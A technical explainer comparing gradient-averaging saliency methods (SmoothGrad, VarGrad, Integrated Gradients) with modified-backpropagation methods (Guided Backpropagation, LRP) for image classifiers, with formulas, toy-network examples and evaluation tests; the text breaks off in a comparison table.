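# Gradient-averaging and modified-backpropagation saliency methods compared: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP

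## What is a saliency map, and how do the two families improve on the gradient?

A saliency map gives each value in a neural network's input a score for its importance to one of the network's outputs. The input is usually an image, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap of its pixels. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) notes that computer vision papers use "saliency map" and "attribution map" as synonyms. The oldest and simplest kind is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Most later methods try to improve on it in one of two ways. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute the true gradient at many inputs and average the results. Guided Backpropagation and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) send a quantity other than the gradient back through the network.

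### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A 224 × 224 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers. A stack of layers converts $x$ into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A convolutional layer also multiplies by a matrix, but it applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

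The same few networks recur in the experiments, nearly always trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2013 challenge set has 1.2 million training images in 1000 classes. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 weight layers, the last three of which are fully connected. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with skip connections that add a block's input to its output, and ends in a single fully connected layer. Inception v3, a successor to Google's GoogLeNet, runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel.

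Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient map for such networks by way of a simpler case. Suppose the logit $S_c$ for class $c$ were a linear function, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight in $w$ would then show how strongly its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

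$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

This array is the gradient map. A large entry marks a pixel where a small change moves the logit a lot, and one backward pass computes all the entries. Simonyan et al. used the logit rather than the class's probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

For comparing methods it helps to write the backward pass out, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, do. For a network with weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_n$ and no ReLU after the last layer,

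$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1} \, W_n^T v_c$$

Here $v_c$ has a 1 in the place of class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Each mask $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU in layer $l$ that was on for this image and a 0 for every one that was off. The calculation runs from right to left. It starts from the chosen logit, multiplies by the transposed weights, sets the entries at ReLUs that were off to zero, and repeats these steps down to the pixels. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives a small example. Four ReLUs receive the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 on the forward pass, and of the gradients 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 that arrive at them on the way back, only the 0.4 gets through.

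The weights in this product are the same for every image, and only the masks depend on the input. The gradient map therefore stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, and then it jumps.

### Speckle and saturation

The gradient map of a photograph looks like speckle, with bright pixels scattered over object and background and only roughly concentrated on the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really decide the class. They moved one image a very short way in a random direction, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A person cannot tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel varied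 widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

Depth may be the cause. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) investigated why very deep networks are hard to train, rather than saliency maps. They built a toy network that maps one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives and the plot of the derivatives resembled a random walk, whereas with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

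Under their theorem, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The proof uses the fact that a gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network whose ReLUs are on. A typical input switches on half the ReLUs in a layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter in common, so each further layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow this decline. In residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a common mean and variance, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

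Later citations overstate how clearly shattering explains the speckle. The theorem holds for random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The theorem also concerns pairs of typical inputs, whereas two images that look identical surely have far more than a quarter of their ReLUs in common. The measurement by Smilkov and colleagues is more direct evidence about trained classifiers, and shattering is a plausible reason for what they saw.

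The gradient has a second fault, saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of the model's output around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give about the smallest example possible, a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

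The outputs of real classifiers also flatten. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) raised the brightness of thirty random ImageNet images from zero to full and recorded GoogLeNet's output. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most at about a fifth of full brightness. Softmax squashes large scores and would produce some levelling by itself, but the logits levelled off as well. Flat logit curves don't prove that the individual gradients are small, because the slope of each curve is the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the pixel value, and large terms in that sum can cancel.

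In the three researchers' best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers set those areas to black, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. So the gradient (here of the probability, not the logit) was high in regions that the prediction did not need. In the altered picture, most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera.

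### Two different questions

Multiplying the gradient map by the input, entry by entry, gives a second basic method, gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input was originally proposed to make saliency maps sharper. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the multiplication has a more basic justification, and illustrates it with two investments. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts she invests in each. Her next dollar should go into the second investment, because its coefficient, which is the gradient, is almost ten times larger. But if she has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, multiplying each amount by its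 coefficient shows that the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second 10,000.

The gradient map measures sensitivity, or how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Gradient × input is an attempt to measure attribution, or how much each part of the input contributes to the actual output, with an all-zero input as the baseline. In a ReLU network without biases, the entries of gradient × input sum exactly to the logit, because the network is a product of matrices once the ReLU masks are fixed. In a network with biases, the sum omits their contribution to the logit.

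Multiplying the gradient by the input has drawbacks. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so if black is zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies it correctly. They add that an edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map where the gradient has none. Multiplying also doesn't fix saturation. In the one-ReLU example at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is zero too.

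### Average the gradient, or replace it

Gradient-averaging methods leave the matrix product above unchanged, evaluate it at many inputs and average the results. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image to reduce speckle. Integrated Gradients uses images on a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual input. This addresses saturation because the line includes images for which the output is still rising.

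Modified-backpropagation methods instead use only the original input and replace the matrices $W_l^T M_l$. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, and LRP distributes the logit backward, layer by layer, in shares called relevance.

Sixt and colleagues divide the methods the same way. They describe a modified method as one that propagates a custom relevance score instead of the gradient, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use the gradient directly. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, also list gradient backpropagation and modified backpropagation as separate groups. Other writers group the methods differently. Akhtar puts Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad and LRP with the methods that use neuron activations, and Smilkov and colleagues group LRP with Integrated Gradients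 because both aim to measure a pixel's overall importance. The division by Sixt and colleagues has the advantage that one can classify a method by reading its backward rule.

The name LRP, however, covers methods in both families. Its most basic rules are LRP-0 and LRP-ε (Sixt and his co-authors write LRP<sub>z</sub>). Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution, followed by multiplication by the input: at each nonlinearity $f$ with input $z$, it uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope $f'(z)$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when it is negative. So in a ReLU network, LRP-ε is gradient × input, as long as the small stabilising constant ε is negligible. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already reported this for all piecewise linear activations. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) introduces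 LRP as an alternative to calculating gradients, which is misleading for these basic rules. With sigmoid units, the ratio and the slope differ, and Ancona's group found that LRP-ε then gave no meaningful maps.

Sixt and colleagues therefore count this rule as a gradient method. It cannot avoid saturation in a ReLU network, although Sundararajan and colleagues credited LRP in general with doing so. It returns zero on their own one-ReLU example. Rules in the modified family, such as the z+ rule, which distributes relevance according to positive contributions only, behave quite differently, so a result for "LRP" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

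### From scores to a picture

Turning the array of scores into a heatmap involves several choices that have nothing to do with the method, and these can affect a reader's impression of the map more than the choice of method does.

A saliency map can keep the sign of the gradient or discard it by taking absolute values. On MNIST, where handwritten digits are always white on black, a positive gradient is a reasonable indication of evidence for the class. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a ball produces a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. However, with absolute values the viewer can no longer tell evidence for a class from evidence against it.

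A saliency map also depends on how the colour channels are combined. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues summed the absolute values in their 2016 paper. A pixel with gradients 0.5, −0.5 and 0 scores 0.5 by the first method and 1 by the second. Adding the signed values would give 0, and the pixel would disappear from the map.

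A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and a colour scale that runs up to the largest of them leaves the map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Some maps also include the original photograph. The 2016 maps of GoogLeNet use the scores to dim or brighten the photograph's pixels, so part of their sharpness comes from the photograph. Even the first published gradient maps were not quite raw, because Simonyan's group averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

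### What a comparison can test

For several years, people judged these methods mainly by looking at the maps. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that none of the early methods had a quantitative evaluation. This is mostly right, though the 2016 paper on GoogLeNet contains one. Ancona and colleagues point out that people judging by eye prefer maps that match their own expectations, so they may rate a map lower even if it follows the network more closely. The goal is faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so researchers test for properties that a faithful map should have.

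If an image contains a monkey and a spoon, the saliency map for "monkey" should differ from the map for "spoon". Comparing the maps for two logits of the same image measures this property, which is called class sensitivity.

A saliency map should also depend on what the network has learned. A weight-randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer starting from the output, and measures how much the map changes. If the map stays the same after the last layer is randomised, it cannot explain the prediction.

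Pixel-removal tests check a saliency map against the model's prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues blanked out the 5000 highest-scoring pixels of an image, about a tenth of it, 100 at a time, and recorded how far the class score fell. Over 150 images, the score fell further when Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels than when the plain gradient did. They had doubts about the test, because an image with pixels blanked out looks unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

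The last kind of test, localisation, measures how much of the map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Even the early gradient maps carried some information about the object's position. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs, with a colour-segmentation step, to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, and reached an error of 46.4% without training on any boxes, against 29.9% for the winner. But a network may also use an object's surroundings. In one image of a cabbage butterfly that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. Those marks count as a mistake in a localisation test, even if the leaf helped the network reach its answer.

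## What do SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average?

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a line from a baseline to the image. Where the gradient is averaged determines what the scores measure and how well each method handles speckle and saturation.

### SmoothGrad and the blurred network

To compute a SmoothGrad map, one adds Gaussian noise to every value in the image, takes the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise and averages the results:

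$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as the standard deviation $\sigma$ divided by the range of the pixel values. On Inception v3 they judged by eye that a level of 10% to 20% worked best, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

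The average has an exact meaning. Let $\tilde S_c(x)$ be the mean logit over all noisy versions of the image $x$, that is, $\tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}[S_c(x + \varepsilon)]$. Since the derivative of a mean is the mean of the derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side by sampling. With enough samples, its map is the true gradient of a blurred network. The blur applies to the logit as a function of the image, not to the image itself. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) and *AdaptGrad* (2024) analyse SmoothGrad as a convolution with a Gaussian.

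The noise level $\sigma$ determines which blurred version of the network the map describes, while the sample count $n$ affects only how precise the map is. The random error of an average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 50 samples leave about a seventh of the spread of a single-sample map, and 800 samples leave about a twenty-eighth.

The noisy copies are also further from the image than the word "local" suggests. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, each copy is about $0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58$ from the original. For comparison, a mid-grey image is about 194 from a black one. People still recognise the object because the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent and the eye averages it out.

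### Setting the noise and the sample count

With $\sigma$ close to zero, SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, including its speckle. More noise averages away the derivatives that fluctuate over short distances, but too much hides the object's shape and produces images unlike the training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best noise level differs from image to image. They also found that adding noise while training the network makes its gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

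*AdaptGrad* points out that Gaussian noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. According to the paper, up to 12.6% of samples fall out of range, and these samples cause much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps. It proposes adaptive sampling as a remedy. The problem is worst for pixels at the ends of the range. For a black pixel, half of all noisy values are negative at any noise level.

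*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) has the most detailed measurements of both settings. It covers 1735 ImageNet images and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. The robust versions are less accurate (51% against 69% for GoogLeNet, and 56% against 76% for ResNet-50).

Bansal et al. fixed the noise at 0.15 and compared the map from 50 samples with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The average SSIM was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but 0.96 and 0.98 for their robust versions. The lower scores seem to conflict with the advice that 50 samples are enough, but Smilkov et al. judged the maps by eye, and Bansal et al. agree that maps can look stable while individual pixel values still change.

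A second experiment compared maps at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3 with a reference map at 0.2. Again, the ordinary networks' maps changed more than the robust networks' maps. In the image where the two ResNets differed most, extra noise made the ordinary network's map noisier and the robust network's map smoother.

SmoothGrad's sensitivity to the sample count is estimation error, which more samples will fix. A different noise level means a different blurred network, whose gradient has no reason to be the same, so a SmoothGrad map means little without its $\sigma$. Bansal and colleagues go too far when they treat both sensitivities as the same defect and hold that the noise level ideally shouldn't affect the map.

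Changes in the map also affect its test scores. When the sample count varied on GoogLeNet, the localisation error for a single image had an average standard deviation of 0.14, compared with a mean error of 0.27. Averages over a dataset hide this variation, which may be why *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) mostly found no significant changes when it compared whole distributions of metric scores under different settings. The exception was a setting that adds SmoothGrad-like noise to another method, Expected Gradients. This setting made the maps simpler and more robust.

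Bansal's group also found that as the sample count rose, the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the plain gradient map of the robust one. In one example, the SSIM between them rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.74 with 800 samples. A user who compared the two maps might conclude that the networks behave alike, although small changes to the input mislead the ordinary one far more easily. Some resemblance is expected, because robust training smooths the network's response and SmoothGrad differentiates a smoothed response. But a clean SmoothGrad map is no evidence that the network itself responds smoothly.

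### Squaring, and what the average cancels

Two variants use the same noisy gradients but combine them differently. Write $g_k$ for the gradient at one pixel value in the $k$-th noisy copy, and $\bar g$ for the mean, which is the SmoothGrad score. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares, and VarGrad takes the variance:

$$\mathrm{SG}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2, \qquad \mathrm{VG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (g_k - \bar g)^2$$

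If one multiplies out the variance, the cross terms reduce it to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 - \bar g^2$, which is how *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes VarGrad. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{SG}^2 = \bar g^2 + \mathrm{VG}$$

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, so it equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad, which is the variance. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. SmoothGrad gives 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give 9. If the gradient is 2 in every copy, SmoothGrad gives 2, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 4 and VarGrad gives 0. SmoothGrad-Squared discards the sign and includes the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out, while VarGrad measures only the fluctuations. VarGrad is therefore zero at every pixel for a linear model, whose gradient is the same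 for every input.

VarGrad shows where the sensitivity to a pixel varies under noise, rather than how large that sensitivity is. In a ReLU network, these are the pixels whose gradients are affected by ReLUs that the noise switches. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) described VarGrad as the variance analogue of SmoothGrad.

In practice the two variants look much the same. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, in which case $\bar g^2$ hardly matters. In the paper's retraining test, both variants did far better than SmoothGrad itself.

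They also report that squaring, which no publication had described, was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore be a SmoothGrad-Squared map, and the two can rank pixels very differently. Variance can affect the map even without squaring. When researchers display the absolute value of $\bar g$, a pixel whose true average gradient is zero still shows a value of about the gradient's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With few samples, pixels with unstable gradients therefore look important in a SmoothGrad map too.

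Any saliency method can replace the gradient in these formulas. For example, SmoothGrad can average Integrated Gradients maps. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that smoothing does not change the underlying method, so the smoothed version responds to input transformations in the same way.

### Integrated Gradients: adding up the change from a baseline

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. With a black baseline, the images on this line are darker versions of the photograph. The score of input value $i$ is

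$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages one partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in the corresponding input value. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the formula to the probability of the top class, but it works equally well for the logit.

The one-ReLU network in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows how Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance from the baseline to get $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the whole rise in the output.

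SmoothGrad does much worse here. A noisy copy of $x = 2$ has a gradient of 1 if it falls below 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected SmoothGrad score is therefore the probability of falling below 1, which is about 0.16 with $\sigma = 1$ and about 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 50 samples, about one run in three would contain no such copy and return zero. SmoothGrad helps with saturation only when the noise is wide enough to reach inputs where the output still rises.

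For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ equal steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Sundararajan's group found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. In the one-ReLU example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993. A single step from an all-zero baseline evaluates the gradient only at the input, so the result is gradient × input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) similarly calls the gradient method a special case of Integrated Gradients.

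### Completeness and the other axioms

The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the change in the output between baseline and input. This property is called completeness, and the proof is short. Let $h(\alpha) = S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the logit along the line. By the chain rule,

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $h(1) - h(0) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$ and each term on the right into $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. This still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, because the function is continuous and the gradient exists almost everywhere.

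If the scores don't add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more steps. Passing this check shows only that the total is right. Completeness holds for any smooth path between the same two endpoints, so a map can pass the check and still assign scores to the wrong pixels.

For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives $(x - x')$ times $w$, entry by entry. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) has $w/2$ in place of $w$, because its integral contains an extra factor of $\alpha$. With $w/2$, the scores would sum to only half the change in the output. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which examine how much maps change when the network's weights are random.

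Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from a list of such properties, which they call axioms:

- **Sensitivity (a).** If the input and the baseline differ in one value only, and the outputs differ, that value must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the one-ReLU example. Completeness implies it.
- **Sensitivity (b).** An input value on which the function doesn't depend receives zero.
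- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function for all inputs must produce the same map, however different their layers are.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble whose members vote.
- **Symmetry preservation.** If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they receive equal scores.

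*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad is also implementation invariant, because it uses only gradients. The paper repeats the original claim that LRP is not implementation invariant. That can't be true of every LRP rule, since LRP-ε in a ReLU network reduces to gradient × input, which depends only on the function and the input.

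Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single fixed path, only Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line, preserves symmetry. This does not make it the one correct method, because each uniqueness result of this kind fixes the permitted class of methods in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes.

Averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms, but can give a different answer from Integrated Gradients. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan's group concede that it is "somewhat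 subjective" which answer is better.

### The baseline changes the answer

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including those in the black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on them. Gradient × input has the same limitation. With a white baseline, the ball could receive a nonzero score, but the white background would score zero.

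An all-zero baseline isn't always black. Many ImageNet networks subtract the average colour from each pixel before the first layer, so an array of zeros represents a mid-grey image. Mid-grey pixels then get a score of zero.

In the one-ReLU network, the choice of baseline can change the score a lot. The input $x = 2$ scores 1 from a baseline of 0, but it scores 0 from a baseline of 1, because the output is 1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. Both scores are correct, since each explains the change in output from its own baseline.

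Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. An adversary can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network gives it a zero score for "elephant", but using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of it in the map. They note that a black image and an image of pure noise both contain no signal, but that black may give cleaner edges. For text they use a zero vector for each word, which matches no real word but works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

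Climate and weather researchers face a similar choice, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives good reasons for and against an explicit baseline. An explicit baseline can help because it makes clear which question the map answers. But a baseline such as a system's average state may never occur in reality, and a model trained on realistic states may respond to it in meaningless ways. The straight line between two states can also pass through unrealistic ones, even when both endpoints are realistic. Similarly, the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which few training images resemble.

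Expected Gradients avoids dependence on a single baseline by averaging over many. In the version *FRInGe* (2026) describes, the method samples reference images from a fixed pool and averages the resulting maps. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score, because most references aren't black at that position. The scores sum to the output for the input minus the average output for the references, so they explain how the output differs from a typical output rather than from the output for a black image.

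### Noise along the path, and other paths

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients that each contain speckle, and its straight path can cross regions where they are especially erratic. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several ways to choose a different path. One of these, Guided Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps, each time changing the input values whose gradients are currently smallest, to avoid the sharply curved regions that contribute noise. Because this path depends on the network, the linearity axiom is no longer guaranteed to hold.

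Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. IG² does almost the opposite of Guided Integrated Gradients and follows a path with steeper gradients to avoid saturated regions. Manifold methods use a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to keep every intermediate image close to the data. Instead of a generative model, the spectral method uses singular value decomposition, which splits an array into components by size, and introduces the most important structure first.

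These refinements sometimes change more than the path. The manifold method that *FRInGe* uses for comparison starts and ends at a generative model's reconstructions, so its path does not quite reach the actual photograph. The method also averages gradients of the probability instead of integrating gradients of the logit. If its maps look cleaner, the cause may therefore be something other than the choice of path.

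*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) has the clearest mathematics. It keeps the straight line but averages over many baselines on it, from the original baseline up to the input. A point on the line contributes only if the sampled baseline lies before it, so points near the input count more often. Averaging over baselines is therefore the same as computing one integral with weights that rise from 0 to 1:

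$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that the sampled baseline lies at or before $\alpha$. With uniform sampling, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, and the scores sum to the output for the actual image minus the average output along the line, so completeness no longer holds in its original form. In the one-ReLU example, the score drops from 1 to 0.25 because the greatest weight falls on the flat part of the function. Giving more weight to images close to the actual one therefore brings back some of the saturation that Integrated Gradients was meant to overcome.

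### Sensitivity against attribution, and the cost of each

SmoothGrad averages gradients at points around the input, so its scores are sensitivities, like the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients averages them along a line from a baseline to the input and gives an attribution, as gradient × input does. Sensitivities depend on the input's units, so rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 and adjusting the network to match divides every SmoothGrad score by 255. The Integrated Gradients scores stay the same.

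| Method | Where it takes the gradients | Score of $x = 2$ in the one-ReLU network | Usual number of backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies of the input | 0.16 ($\sigma = 1$), 0.02 ($\sigma = 0.5$) | about 50 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | noisy copies of the input | 0.16, 0.02 | about 50 |
| VarGrad | noisy copies of the input | 0.13, 0.02 | about 50 |
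| Integrated Gradients | a line from baseline to input | 1 (baseline 0), 0 (baseline 1) | 20 to 300 |

Each backward pass also requires a forward pass, so a SmoothGrad map takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a gradient map. To reduce computation, Hooker and colleagues used only 15 samples for SmoothGrad and 25 steps for Integrated Gradients, but applying one method on top of the other still takes 15 × 25 = 375 passes per image. The version of Expected Gradients in *FRInGe* uses eight references with 16 points each, which takes 128 passes. A graphics processor can compute many of these passes at once, because the noisy copies are independent of one another, as are the points on a straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients must compute its steps in order, because each gradient determines where the path goes next.

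## How do Guided Backpropagation and LRP alter the backward pass?

Like the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP each need only one backward pass, but they change its rules. Guided Backpropagation lets fewer gradient signals back through each ReLU. LRP divides the logit's value among the neurons, layer by layer, moving backward through the network.

### A network with two inputs

The inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. They feed three hidden units without biases:

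$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1, \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 0$$

Logit A adds up the hidden units with weights 1, −2 and 1, so its value is $3 - 2 + 0 = 1$.

The gradient's backward pass starts with those three weights. Unit $h_3$ is off, so its signal becomes zero. Unit $h_1$ sends 1 to both inputs. Unit $h_2$ sends −2 to $x_1$ and +2 to $x_2$, because $x_2$ enters it with a minus sign. The gradient is therefore (−1, 3), and gradient × input is (−2, 3), whose entries sum to the logit.

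Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also gives (−2, 3). The network has no biases, so no hidden unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input, and the gradient stays constant. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.5 gives about (−0.92, 2.92). The noise reverses the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ in about 8% of the noisy copies of the input, which turns $h_2$ off and $h_3$ on.

### Three rules for the ReLU

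Let $z$ be the value that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and $r$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The gradient and two of its relatives differ only in when they let $r$ through:

| Method | Passes $r$ down if | Map for logit A |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $z > 0$ | (−1, 3) |
| DeconvNet | $r > 0$ | (0, 2) |
| Guided Backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $r > 0$ | (1, 1) |

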